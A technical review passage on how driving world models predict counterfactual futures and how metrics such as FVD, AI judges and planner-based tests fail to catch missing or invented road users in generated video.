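$O_{t+k}$ is the recorded grid of occupied space $k$ steps ahead, and $T_k$ converts a position $v'$ seen from the new path into the corresponding position in the recording. Obstacles can no longer vanish from the training examples. But other road users move exactly as they did in the recording, so a pedestrian never jumps back and a car never brakes for the vehicle about to hit it. Using this model to train a driving policy raised the policy's NAVSIM score by 1.7 points, but NAVSIM also assumes that other traffic doesn't react to the vehicle.

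A model can also move other vehicles as instructed without being able to predict how they would move. When the Wisconsin group specified sideways movements for other road users, the generated vehicles moved 0.96 metres for each metre requested, and pedestrians 0.84 metres. This is useful for staging a test, but a planner at the side street lacks the information to choose which movement to request. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* tested two world models in simulation, where the true outcome of an untaken action is available, and found that their direct predictions failed to match it.

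### A high reward for a wrong video

Like Drive-WM's score, Video2Reward's rating can rise when the half-hidden car is missing from the video. Improving the reward network would not help, because its input contains no trace of the missing car.

The network also does not receive the requested path. If the planner requests a constant speed but the generated vehicle brakes, Video2Reward scores the braking, and the planner uses that score for holding speed. A developer could catch this mismatch by estimating the path from the video and comparing it with the request, as the team did in its Waymo test. The reward system described in the paper does not include this check, and the check would still not detect a car that vanished from the video.

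Video2Reward's scores for distorted videos are harder to predict. It was trained on CARLA's own images, in which cars do not melt or fade, so it could score a video of such a car too high or too low. ReSim and Video2Reward also both learned about crashes from CARLA. Training ReSim with CARLA data may therefore have led to better choices by making the failures in its videos easier for Video2Reward to recognise, without making them more accurate. Running Video2Reward on real accident footage would show how well it recognises crashes outside the simulator, but the ReSim paper reports no such test.

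## A simulator test of what predicted videos leave out

A recorded drive shows the outcome of only one action, not what would have happened if the ego vehicle had, for example, braked instead of holding its speed. A simulator can rerun the same scene with a different action. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Purdue University and the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence used such reruns to test Vista and a second world model, DrivingWorld. They report in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that when another car pulled out or cut in, the models' videos on average looked more like a run of the same scene without that maneuver than the run with it.

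### Two questions about one drive

Suppose the ego vehicle passed the side street at a steady speed and the camera then recorded a car pulling out. An investigator wants to know what the camera would have recorded if the ego vehicle had accelerated. In a correct answer, the same car pulls out at the same moment, and only the view of it and the direct effects of the ego vehicle's motion differ. Zhang and colleagues have this kind of question in mind for incident analysis, safety audits and liability disputes, where a complete recording exists.

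The usual way to put this to a driving world model is to give it the footage up to the decision and the alternative action. The result is a direct prediction, and it comes from a different distribution than the one the investigator needs:

$$\underbrace{p(Y \mid H, a')}_{\text{direct prediction}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^+)}_{\text{counterfactual prediction}}$$

$H$ is the history up to the decision, $a'$ is the alternative action, and $Y$ is the video that follows. $F^+$ is the factual continuation, the footage recorded after $H$ while the vehicle carried out its original action. The first expression covers all the futures that could follow $H$ if the vehicle takes $a'$. The second covers the videos that would have followed $a'$ in this particular drive, given $F^+$.

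The team writes both as averages over $w$, the state of the world, including whatever the camera could not see:

$$p(Y \mid H, a') = \int p(w \mid H)\, p(Y \mid w, a')\, dw$$

$$p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^+) = \int p(w \mid H, F^+)\, p(Y \mid w, a')\, dw$$

The two lines differ only in the weight that each possible world receives. If the history suggests a 20% chance that a car is about to pull out, the worlds in which it does have a combined weight of 0.2 in a direct prediction. Once the recording shows that the car did pull out, their weight rises to 1, and every counterfactual video should contain the event. Inferring the state of the world from the outcome in this way is called abduction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes a supposed counterfactual rollout that lacks a calibrated estimate of the hidden factors as "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

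More training data cannot turn one kind of prediction into the other. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), which studies simulated physical systems rather than driving, proves this and gives a small example. One action produces a random number $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second action produces $x$ in one possible world and $1-x$ in another. Recordings from the two worlds would look the same, because each recording contains only one action and both $x$ and $1-x$ are evenly spread. But if the first action produced 0.1, the second would have produced 0.1 in one world and 0.9 in the other. Only an additional assumption can determine which is correct. Zhang and colleagues assume that the other road users would have moved exactly as they did, and they built simulator runs in which this is true.

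### Running one world three times

The benchmark uses 72 placements in the CARLA simulator, each of which sets the starting positions of the ego vehicle and one other vehicle in one of three towns. Both vehicles follow a fixed script. The team changed the ego vehicle's speed in up to three ways per placement, which gave 186 cases, and recorded three runs for each case. In the factual run, the ego vehicle drives as scripted and the event happens, such as a car pulling out of a side street. In the second run, $P$, the ego vehicle makes the speed change and the event happens as before. In the third, $U$, the ego vehicle makes the speed change but the other vehicle never begins its manoeuvre, so the car stays in the side street. The models never receive $P$ or $U$, which are used only for scoring.

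Each run has 25 frames at 10 frames a second. The first 15 are the shared history, and the models have to predict the last 10, which cover one second of driving. Starting with the first predicted frame, the alternative action multiplies the distance the ego vehicle covers between frames by 1.6 to accelerate, 0.4 to brake or 0 to stop. The vehicle stays on its original path, so the test involves no steering. The event is a car emerging from a side street in 60 cases, a vehicle cutting in ahead in 45, and the vehicle in front braking in 81. The team also recorded ten pedestrian crossings but considered them too few to report.

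Scripted traffic makes an exact reference possible, but real drivers react. Zhang and colleagues justify the one-second window on the grounds that drivers need about a second to notice something and respond. The assumption that traffic doesn't react fails over a longer period. In their example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the ego vehicle had slowed down would keep walking. The speed changes are also unrealistically abrupt, since a factor of 0 stops the car between one frame and the next. Neither model can have been trained on footage of such a stop, which may have made its predictions worse.

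### Measuring how much of the event a video contains

To score a generated video $\hat Y$, the team compares it with both references. An image network, DINOv2, turns each frame into a list of features, and $s$ is the average similarity between the features of corresponding frames. The recovered fraction is

$$\mathrm{Rec}(\hat Y)=\frac{\Delta(\hat Y)-\Delta(U)}{\Delta(P)-\Delta(U)}, \qquad \Delta(\hat Y)=s(\hat Y,P)-s(\hat Y,U)$$

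The recovered fraction is 0 for a video identical to $U$, which lacks the event, and 1 for a video identical to $P$, which reproduces it. Suppose $P$ and $U$ have a similarity of 0.96, so $\Delta(P)=0.04$ and $\Delta(U)=-0.04$. A video with a similarity of 0.883 to $P$ and 0.900 to $U$ has $\Delta=-0.017$, and its recovered fraction is $0.023/0.08$, or about 0.29.

The score is a position on a scale between two references, so 0.29 does not mean that the car appeared in 29% of the videos. A video so blurred that it resembles both references equally would score 0.5. The direct predictions mostly scored below 0.5, so blur alone cannot explain their results.

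### What the direct predictions left out

The two models differ in type and in how much history they use. DrivingWorld is an autoregressive model with a billion parameters that predicts each frame from the previous 15. It describes a frame with 512 image tokens and two tokens for the vehicle's position and heading. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2024) found in *DrivingWorld* that the image tokens can mask the effect of the other two, so they gave those two more weight to make the video follow the requested path.

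Vista is a diffusion model that can start from up to three frames. A model needs three consecutive frames to work out a car's position, speed and acceleration (Gao, Yang and colleagues, *Vista*, 2024). Zhang and colleagues say that Vista started from an anchor frame in their test. If it received only that frame, it had no direct information about how the other vehicle was moving.

The table gives the recovered fraction for direct predictions and for a repaired version that also uses the recorded continuation.

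| Event | Vista, direct | Vista, repaired | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Vehicle in front brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The side street is the clearest test because the event is visible only in the continuation. In the example videos, neither model shows the car emerging. When another vehicle cuts in, Vista removes it from the scene, while DrivingWorld leaves it in its original lane. The score counts both as leaving out the event, but only Vista's output is a hallucinated state, because the vehicle vanishes after the camera has recorded it. DrivingWorld's output is a possible future, since the vehicle could have stayed in its lane.

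The team included the braking cases as a control. When the ego vehicle accelerates, the vehicle in front looks larger whether or not it brakes, so $P$ and $U$ look similar. Small changes in the image features can then shift the score a lot, and even the repaired videos score only 0.59 and 0.55. These cases make up 81 of the 186, so the overall averages understate how much the repair helps at a side street. A separate check flagged 19 cases, many with little visible difference between the two references, but excluding them did not change the comparison.

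The low scores do not depend on the image network. With CLIP instead, the direct predictions scored 0.33 for Vista and 0.24 for DrivingWorld. The scores hardly varied across five repetitions with different random noise, but the published margins cover only this noise, not the choice of scenes. Up to three cases share a placement, so there are fewer independent scenes than cases. Both models learned from real footage but were tested on CARLA's rendered images, which the team acknowledges as a limitation.

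### Copying the recorded car into the new view

The repair requires no training. A depth-estimating network first estimates the distance to each pixel in the recorded continuation, turning the footage into a cloud of coloured points. The system then calculates where the camera would have been under the alternative action and projects the points into that view. The world model fills in whatever the recording did not show, such as the road behind a bus. The system then restores the pixels copied from the recording and blends their edges into the generated image.

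The repair also made the videos look more like $P$. LPIPS, a measure of visual difference, fell from 0.423 to 0.169 for Vista and from 0.291 to 0.211 for DrivingWorld. But the world models contributed little to recovering the event. Copying pixels and leaving the direct prediction in the gaps already gave a recovered fraction of 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld.

DrivingWorld even lost part of the event when it filled the gaps. Its score fell from 0.67 to 0.52 and returned to 0.67 only when the system restored the copied pixels. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to passing the whole image through the tokenizer and decoder. The loss affected a vehicle that the input already contained, and GAIA-1's tokenizer could lose a half-hidden car in a similar way.

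To find out which evidence mattered, the team copied pixels from a single frame and varied its source. These results come from one repetition.

| Source of the copied pixels | Recovered fraction, Vista | Recovered fraction, DrivingWorld | LPIPS, Vista | LPIPS, DrivingWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same drive, same moment | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.225 | 0.261 |
| Same drive, half a second earlier | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.276 | 0.323 |
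| Last frame of the history | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.229 | 0.290 |
| A different drive with a similar event | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.564 | 0.556 |
| None (direct prediction) | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.419 | 0.291 |

Pixels from a different drive recover almost as much of the "event" as the correct ones, because that drive also shows a vehicle emerging or cutting in. A high recovered fraction therefore doesn't mean that the right car is in the right place. The mismatch shows up in LPIPS, which is much higher for the pixels from the different drive.

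*Counterfactual World Models* uses the observed outcome differently, in simulated systems such as a boat in an unseen current. It predicts the outcome of another action as

$$\hat z_{t+1}(a') = \mu(z_t, a') + \big[z_{t+1} - \mu(z_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $z_{t+1}$ is the observed outcome of the original action $a_t$, and $\mu$ is the world model's average prediction. The term in brackets is how far the current pushed the boat from the model's prediction. The method adds the same push to the prediction for the other heading. In four simulators, this correction raised the share of variation in the true outcomes that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. The method works when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time, and it can fail at sudden contacts, which would include a collision.

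On a data-centre processor, Vista takes about 90 seconds to generate a repaired one-second video, compared with 47 seconds for a direct prediction. DrivingWorld takes about 108 seconds, compared with 45. Both are fast enough for an investigator to use.

### Tests with more actions and more time

*BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) provides a CARLA dataset that is closer to the choice a planner faces. Each of its 606 decision points has one history and 13 futures. One future shows what an expert program did, and the others show accelerating, braking, and steering left or right, each at three strengths. Every intervention lasts 2.5 seconds before the expert takes over again. The paper does not claim that the futures are exact counterfactuals, because it replays each route from the start instead of restoring a saved simulator state.

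The models in this benchmark predict a path and several measurements, such as the smallest distance to another road user, rather than video. A model given both the history and the action had an average path error of 2.20 metres, compared with 4.90 for one given only the action and 4.24 for one given only the history. Its predictions also led to better choices on average than a fixed preference based on the training data. But they were too imprecise for cautious decisions to intervene: when Khanzada and colleagues added a safety rule that allowed for the model's errors in predicted distance, the rule rejected every intervention.

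Neither benchmark tests whether models that predict occupied space, rather than video, follow an unusual path. Recordings contain only one path per scene, so such a model may learn which paths usually go with which scenes instead of how a path changes the view. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Bae, 2026) introduces a test with common, rare and entirely unfamiliar paths.

### A planner has no recording of the next second

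A planner deciding whether to hold speed has $H$ and $a'$ but not $F^+$, because the continuation has not happened yet. A faster computer would not remove this limit, because there would still be no continuation to copy. Zhang and colleagues say their method answers questions about past drives, and they leave decisions on the road to future work. In the pixel-source test, the closest match to the planner's situation is the last frame of the history, which scored only 0.35 and 0.36.

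A perfect model of how the world works would not remove the limit either. In *Counterfactual World Models*, a planner that knew the simulator exactly but did not know the hidden disturbance or the outcome found an action that would have reached the goal in 14–23% of events. The method that used the observed outcome found one in 35–69%. A planner choosing between holding speed and braking doesn't know the disturbance or the outcome either, because it has to choose before the driver in the side street does.

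*Twin Rollouts* (Ma, Shi and Xu, 2026) proposes comparing manoeuvres under the same assumptions by generating two futures from the same random noise and changing only the action. In a system like Drive-WM, this could prevent "hold speed" from being chosen just because its video happened to show a quieter street. But both futures would still come from the same world model, so both could wrongly show a side street as empty. The framework has not yet been tested in experiments.

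### An omitted car and an empty street

The runs with and without the event have the same history, apart from small rendering differences. A direct prediction therefore has the same input in both cases and cannot match both outcomes. A video that scores 0.29 when the car pulls out would score 0.71 if the true outcome were that the car stayed waiting. Averaged over the two outcomes, every direct prediction scores exactly 0.5, however good the model is.

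The benchmark counts only the runs in which something happened. If a car pulls out after one in five similar histories, a perfectly calibrated model would show the event in a fifth of its videos and score about 0.2 on these cases, less than Vista's 0.29. The low scores therefore show that direct prediction cannot reconstruct a particular drive, but not that either model underestimates how often cars pull out. Testing that would require many similar histories in which the event happens as often as on real roads. The Wisconsin group's accident test is better evidence of such a bias, because the danger is usually in view half a second before an impact.

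If an earlier frame showed a car, a predicted video that leaves it out contradicts the observations, even if another vehicle has since hidden the car. The planner by Papais et al. therefore keeps a hypothesis about such a hidden road user, and in their example it leaves that road user more room. But if no frame has shown the car, a video of an empty side street is one of the futures that the history allows, so it reflects unresolved uncertainty and doesn't mean that the model is broken.

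The error comes when a planner treats that video as evidence that the street is empty. The model made the video $\hat Y$ from the history, the action and random noise, none of which contains new information about what is behind the van:

$$p(\text{car} \mid H, a', \hat Y) = p(\text{car} \mid H)$$

If the history justifies a 20% chance that a car is hidden behind the van, the chance is still 20% after the model generates a video of an empty street. Generating many videos can give an estimate of the probability that the model assigns to a car, but that probability may be wrong. Only a real image that shows the area behind the van can settle whether a car is there.

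Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated what happens when a planner dismisses a hidden road user. A pedestrian emerges from behind an obstacle, and the planner starts with a set belief that someone is there. With an initial belief of zero, 75.0% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 5.3% at a belief of 0.8. When the pedestrian rushed out, the rates were 100% and 0%. In one example, the belief faded to zero only because the pedestrian stayed out of sight, and the vehicle accelerated and hit them. The simulation used no generated video, but a planner that takes an empty video as proof that no one is there would make the same mistake. Successful runs took longer with the higher initial belief, 8.7 seconds instead of 6.4. Every test scenario contained a pedestrian, so the results do not show how often a cautious vehicle would slow down when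 no one is there.

A planner can allow for both futures. In *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) plan for the likely case, in which nobody emerges, while keeping a safe response available for any rule-abiding road user who could be hidden. As the vehicle sees more of the road, it can rule out some hidden road users and drive less cautiously. Their safety guarantee assumes that the vehicle correctly detects everything in view, and they tested the method only in simulation. They cite reports of real collisions with hidden road users in San Francisco, where a Waymo vehicle hit a car hidden by a city bus in October 2023 and another hit a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck four months later.

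## Why realism scores miss invented and missing objects

The most common realism score for generated driving video is the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which DriveDreamer, DrivingGPT and ReSim all report. It measures how closely a set of generated videos resembles a set of real ones, and lower is better. A model can score well and still lose a half-hidden car at a side street. Newer tests measure single objects or how a planner reacts to the video, but they also have gaps.

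### How the Fréchet video distance works

FVD comes from Unterthiner, Marinier and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video*. The computation uses I3D, a network that learned to recognise human actions in YouTube videos and turns each video into a list of numbers, its features. From the features of the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$), one calculates the means $\mu$ and the covariances $\Sigma$, which describe how the features vary together:

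$$\mathrm{FVD} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

This formula does not link a generated video to the street it is supposed to continue. If a model produced a thousand perfect futures but assigned each to the wrong street, every forecast would be wrong, yet the FVD of the generated frames would not change. Unterthiner and colleagues acknowledge that FVD compares only distributions, whereas older measures compare each generated frame with the true one. Scoring the history and future as one clip can reveal a future that clearly breaks with its history, but a car that fails to appear causes no such break.

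Suppose someone copies 1,000 real clips and deletes one pedestrian, 60 metres ahead, from one of the copies. In an image of 1,600 by 900 pixels from a camera with a 70-degree view, the pedestrian is about 11 pixels wide and 32 tall. FVD needs smaller, square frames, and at 224 by 224 pixels the pedestrian covers about 13 of some 50,000 pixels. If the deletion shifts that clip's features by a distance $\delta$, the FVD between the $N$ originals and their copies satisfies

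$$\mathrm{FVD} \le \frac{\delta^2}{N}$$

Suppose losing a pedestrian shifts one of 1,000 clips by 5, an invented figure. The limit on the change in FVD is then 25/1,000, or 0.025. That is too small to notice beside the nuScenes scores of ReSim (50.4) and Vista (89.4). It would also be hard to distinguish from sampling noise, since FVD is usually above zero even between two random samples from the same collection. Losing a pedestrian in ten of the clips would raise the limit only to 0.25. At 50 km/h, the ego vehicle would reach the pedestrian in 4.3 seconds.

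### Good frames, bad motion

FVD also reacts weakly to unrealistic motion. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) warped or blurred real videos, either identically in every frame or differently from frame to frame, which made the video wobble. Single frames were about equally poor in both sets, and FVD was only 4% to 36% higher for the wobbling videos, depending on the dataset. In one example, the wobbling videos got a better (lower) FVD than the steady ones, 310.52 against 317.10, though their frames were slightly less distorted.

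They also froze generated videos by repeating the first frame, then selected 2,048 of 16,384 frozen videos to make FVD as low as possible. For one model of time-lapse skies, the selected frozen videos scored 116, better than the 157 for its ordinary moving videos. None of these collections shows driving, where a car that wrongly stands still can mislead a planner. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) calls FVD "essentially blind" to unrealistic repetition over time. GAIA-1 produced such repetition when it always chose the most likely token.

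I3D is part of the cause. It can recognise someone playing the saxophone by detecting the saxophone, so it can largely ignore movement. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, split the distance into the contributions of different features. Appearance contributed more than flicker with I3D, but less with VideoMAE-v2, a network that learns from unlabelled video. Luo, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond FVD*, propose a replacement that uses other features, does not assume that they follow a normal distribution, and needs only 16% as many samples to give a stable score. Such changes make a flickering car easier to detect, but they don't help with a car missing from one video in a thousand, because they still compare sets of videos.

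### An audit of single videos

In October 2025, Baraldi, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents*, examined generated scenes for five kinds of fault:

- Visual quality: blurred areas or deformed objects, such as a misshapen truck from MagicDriveDiT.
- Temporal consistency: objects that appear, vanish or change abruptly. In a video from Open-Sora Plan, a blue car suddenly emerges from the back of a truck.
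- Traffic adherence: breaches of traffic rules. In a Cosmos video, a truck crosses the road while the signals change in an inconsistent order.
- Physical conformity: impossible motion or floating objects. A car in a Vista video changes direction between two frames, and traffic lights later hang in the air.
- Condition consistency: departures from the text, boxes or other inputs that steer the video.

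An invented or missing car would usually lower a video's temporal consistency score, but only if the video shows the car appearing or disappearing. An invented road marking may not move at all. The earlier paper by Zeng and colleagues, which reported DriveDreamer's vanishing parked cars, also shows a frame where the model added a plausible but meaningless marking to the lane.

The team scored scenes that driving models and general video models generated from the nuScenes validation set. When a model needed text, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote a caption from the first frame. VideoScore, an AI model fine-tuned to rate video, scored visual quality, temporal consistency and condition consistency from 1 to 4. Qwen-72B, a general model, scored the other two criteria.

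| Model | Visual | Temporal | Condition | Physical | Traffic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Open-Sora Plan | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Cosmos | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Panacea | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| MagicDriveDiT | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

Temporal consistency was the lowest or joint-lowest score for every model, but it ranged only from 1.9 to 2.2, so it hardly separates them. The 0.3 gap between Vista and Panacea comes entirely from the two categories that Qwen-72B scored, so a different judge for those categories could have changed the ranking.

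The models also had different tasks. Panacea generates 8 frames, Vista 25, Cosmos 120 and MagicDriveDiT 129, and errors have more time to accumulate in a longer video. Baraldi and colleagues suggest this as a reason for Panacea's good result, but length cannot be the whole explanation, since MagicDriveDiT has the longest videos and the best average. MagicDriveDiT and Panacea both receive extra information about the scene's layout, while Vista, Open-Sora Plan and Cosmos work from images and text. If the layout comes from the recording's labels, as in DriveDreamer's first training stage, the higher averages don't show that these two models would forecast traffic better. Resolution also differs, from 256 by 512 pixels for Panacea to 848 by 1,600 for MagicDriveDiT.

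### AI models as judges

Baraldi and colleagues call such AI scores a proxy and consider human annotation the most reliable method. Training the AI judge on human ratings of driving video is one way to bring its scores closer to human judgments. In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 human annotations with scores and written reasons, then trained an evaluation model to imitate them. They report that the model also works on videos from world models absent from its training data.

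A judge that receives only the generated video has no information about what happened on the real street. It may detect that a headlight visible in one frame is gone in the next. But if no frame shows a car that was on the street, better training cannot help the judge, just as it could not help ReSim's reward network.

A judge can also mark down a correct prediction. Under the WorldLens criteria for behavioural safety, sudden collisions get low ratings and smooth, lawful motion gets high ones. If a car really pulls out in front of the ego vehicle, the accurate video may therefore get a worse safety rating than one in which the car stays put. The audit's traffic adherence criterion has the same problem when a real driver runs a red light. These criteria make sense for generating ordinary traffic, but in the Wisconsin group's crash scenes they would give better ratings to the futures that Vista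 and GEM generated without the collision.

### Counting objects that vanish

The *DrivingGen* benchmark checks individual road users. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (January 2026) used it to test 14 models on 400 scenes from around the world, including fog, snow and night driving. Each model generated 100 frames per scene. Half of the scenes also specify a path for the ego vehicle.

To measure object consistency, the benchmark detects road users in the first frame with YOLOv10 and tracks them with SAM2. It cuts each one out of every frame and compares the cut-out's features with those from the previous and first frames, so a car that gradually turns into a van lowers the score.

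A second measure checks whether road users disappear unnaturally. For each road user that vanishes, the benchmark selects the first and last frames where it is visible, marks it with a green box, and adds the first frame without it. Cosmos-Reason1, an AI model that accepts images and text, then classifies the disappearance as natural or unnatural. A disappearance is natural if, for example, the road user moved out of view or another vehicle blocked it from view. The score is the share of videos without an unnatural disappearance. These are results for seven of the 14 models on the scenes without a specified path.

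| Model | FVD | Object consistency | Videos without an unnatural disappearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 524 | 0.59 | 86.6% |
| CogVideoX | 621 | 0.76 | 76.6% |
| Vista | 676 | 0.64 | 82.1% |
| Kling 2.1 | 693 | 0.80 | 94.4% |
| GEM | 770 | 0.61 | 77.9% |
| Gen-3 Alpha Turbo | 801 | 0.82 | 95.0% |
| VaViM | 1,447 | 0.77 | 97.5% |

VaViM had the worst FVD of all 14 models and the best disappearance score, while CogVideoX had the third-best FVD and the worst disappearance score. A developer who chose by FVD alone could therefore pick a model whose cars disappear more often. By average rank across all measures, the commercial general-purpose models Kling and Gen-3 came first and second. Vista, the highest-ranked driving model, came sixth.

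VaViM's result needs caution because its videos may contain little movement, which would make objects less likely to vanish. Its score for the quality of the ego vehicle's path, which penalises such videos, was among the lowest. Zhou and colleagues correct their measure of whole-scene consistency for slow videos, but they describe no such correction for disappearances.

With about 200 scenes per half of the benchmark, a score of 82% has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. The scores also depend on which scenes are used. CogVideoX rose from 76.6% to 89.8% on the scenes with a specified path, while Cosmos-Predict1 fell from 88.0% to 79.6%.

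The method tracks only road users that YOLOv10 finds in the first frame, so it misses cars that appear from nowhere in later frames and half-hidden cars that the detector overlooks. A video that loses five cars also counts the same as a video that loses one. The team compared six of its measures with human preferences, but not object consistency or disappearance, so it is unclear how often people would agree with Cosmos-Reason1.

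### Testing video on a driving model

*Drive&Gen* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, October 2025), a collaboration with the robotaxi company Waymo, replaces the visual judge with a planner. It assumes that two videos of the same traffic should lead to the same driving, even if the cars have different colours. Its generator takes the bounding boxes of road users, a road map, the ego vehicle's path, the weather and the sun's position, and produces 17 frames of 128 by 128 pixels.

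For each scene, the planner proposes ten paths from the real video, $\tau_i$, and ten from the generated one, $\tau'_j$. The distance between the two sets is

$$T=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\min_j\lVert\tau_i-\tau'_j\rVert+\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\min_i\lVert\tau_i-\tau'_j\rVert$$

The distance between the two sets is based on how far each path is from the nearest path in the other set. The test then shuffles all 20 paths into two new groups 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a larger distance than the original grouping, the planner is behaving differently on the two videos and the generated video fails. Even with perfect videos, about 5% of scenes would fail by chance.

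| Generated video | FVD | Distance from the recorded path over 5 s | Scenes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the real video | 39.9 | 0.86 | 69.6% |
| Without the boxes | 39.0 | 1.12 | 55.3% |
| Changed to rain | 151.3 | 0.87 | 69.3% |
| Changed to night | 493.4 | 0.88 | 67.7% |

On real video, the distance from the recorded path was 0.75. Removing the boxes improved FVD slightly, even though it put cars in very different places. FVD rose twelvefold when the scene changed to night with the same traffic layout, because night driving is rare in the real set. In both cases the planner's behaviour matched the change in traffic much better than FVD did.

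Still, 55.3% of scenes passed when the generator had no information about where the other vehicles should be. In many of those scenes, other traffic probably had little effect on the planned path. Ten paths per video may also be too few to reveal a small difference. A pass means only that the test found no difference, so it doesn't show that every car is in place.

Comparing a planner's paths on real and generated video can fail to reveal a missing object if the planner ignores such objects. Suppose the planner has never learned to slow down for half-hidden cars, and the generator leaves one out. The planner holds its speed in both videos, so the paths match and the generated video passes the test. A planner that brakes for the car in the real video would expose the error. The test is therefore least sensitive to the hazards that the planner handles worst, where developers most need a warning.

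Shared training data or low resolution can cause this, and these frames are even smaller than Drive-WM's. The planner can also react to image errors too small for a person to notice, so a failed test doesn't prove that the traffic is wrong. Wang and colleagues state that the test doesn't assess physical realism or the consequences for road safety.

Using several planners and detectors would make it less likely that they all miss the same error. WorldLens runs the planners UniAD or VAD on generated video, along with separate networks for detection, tracking and mapping. Liang and colleagues found that detection or segmentation accuracy could fall by 30–50% even on attractive videos, similar to the drop in Drive-WM's own test.

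### Comparing many samples with one recorded future

None of these tests checks whether events happen as often in the generated videos as on the road. *DriveOddsBench* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this, even though each recorded history has only one real future. It uses 11 models to generate 16 futures for each of 200 histories, then measures quantities such as the gap to the vehicle ahead.

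If the generated futures have the right probabilities, the real gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 17 values, so it should be the smallest or largest in 2 out of 17 cases, or 11.8%. This holds for every history, so the team could combine results from very different streets without knowing the true odds on any of them.

What actually happened fell outside all 16 sampled futures in 28% of cases for Orbis 2, the lowest share of any model, 51% for Vista, and 61% for the worst model. In one example, the vehicle ahead braked, but it didn't brake in any of Orbis 2's 16 futures. A planner that treated those futures as the full range of possibilities would have had no reason to prepare for braking.

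Five models had a significant skew in the gap, some generating gaps that were too large and others gaps that were too small, so the errors did not always make the traffic look safer. Vista tended to avoid collisions in the crash test, but in this more ordinary traffic its gaps were too small on average. This may be partly because it received only the last frame of the history.

A forecast that ignored the particular street and drew outcomes from similar scenes would still pass this rank test, because its overall frequencies would be correct. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured how well the samples fit the particular history, and Vista and VaViM did worse than such a general forecast. The benchmark does not count missing cars directly. If its tracker loses a vehicle, the benchmark keeps the last measured position, so a car that vanishes can look like one whose distance stopped changing.

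### Which measures could run in a moving vehicle

DriveOddsBench needs a recording of what happened next, and Drive&Gen's planner test needs real video of the same seconds. Distance from the human driver's path and detection precision against labels also require information that doesn't exist when the planner has to choose. The recovered fraction from the simulator test needs two reference runs of the same scene. Developers can use all of these measures offline, but a vehicle cannot use any of them to check a prediction of the next three seconds before it acts.

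FVD doesn't require the recorded future that matches each generated video, but it compares whole sets of videos, so it can't score the single video a planner is using.

AI judges and DrivingGen's object measures can work on a single generated video, so in principle they could run before the vehicle acts. However, the full DrivingGen suite takes one to two days for 400 videos on one processor, or about four to seven minutes per video. A much faster version would detect a car that vanishes during the video but would still miss one that the world model never generated. To detect that omission, a vehicle would need signals of the world model's uncertainty or another source of information about the street.

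## Warning signals from the model itself

A vehicle has to act before it can check a prediction against the real future, but it can measure how the world model behaves while generating the prediction. If five videos of the same manoeuvre differ widely, the model may have learned too little about the situation. In 2024, Gao and colleagues used this variation in their world model, Vista, to score driving manoeuvres. Later work on simulated control tasks and robots added other signals and measured how well they track errors.

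### Vista's reward for agreement

Vista's reward requires neither an object detector nor a record of what a human driver did. The model starts from the same frame $c$ and the same action $a$ several times, each time with different random noise, and produces $M$ latent videos $D^{(m)}$. If $\mu'$ is their average, the reward is

$$R(c,a)=\exp\left[\mathrm{avg}\left(-\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(D^{(m)}-\mu'\big)^2\right)\right]$$

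The reward is calculated from the variance of each latent value across the samples, averaged over the whole clip. It is 1 if all samples are identical and falls towards 0 as they diverge. It builds on an earlier observation that generative models produce more varied output in unfamiliar conditions.

To test the reward, Gao and colleagues took 1,500 cases from Waymo's dataset, which Vista was not trained on, and added random offsets to the human drivers' paths. The average reward fell as the altered paths moved further from the originals. In a second test, correct commands, such as "turn left", earned an average reward of 0.892, and random commands earned 0.878. Undoing the exponential gives average variances of roughly 0.114 and 0.130.

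A planner needs the reward to rank two paths correctly in a single scene, and these averages don't show how often it does. The test by ReSim's developers comes closer to measuring this, and their scores suggest that Vista's reward was higher for the better of two paths in about 63% of scenes, compared with 50% by chance. Distance from the human's path is also a poor measure of danger, since a path half a metre to one side may be just as safe. Gao and colleagues make this criticism themselves and show a case where their reward was a better measure of a path's quality than the distance was.

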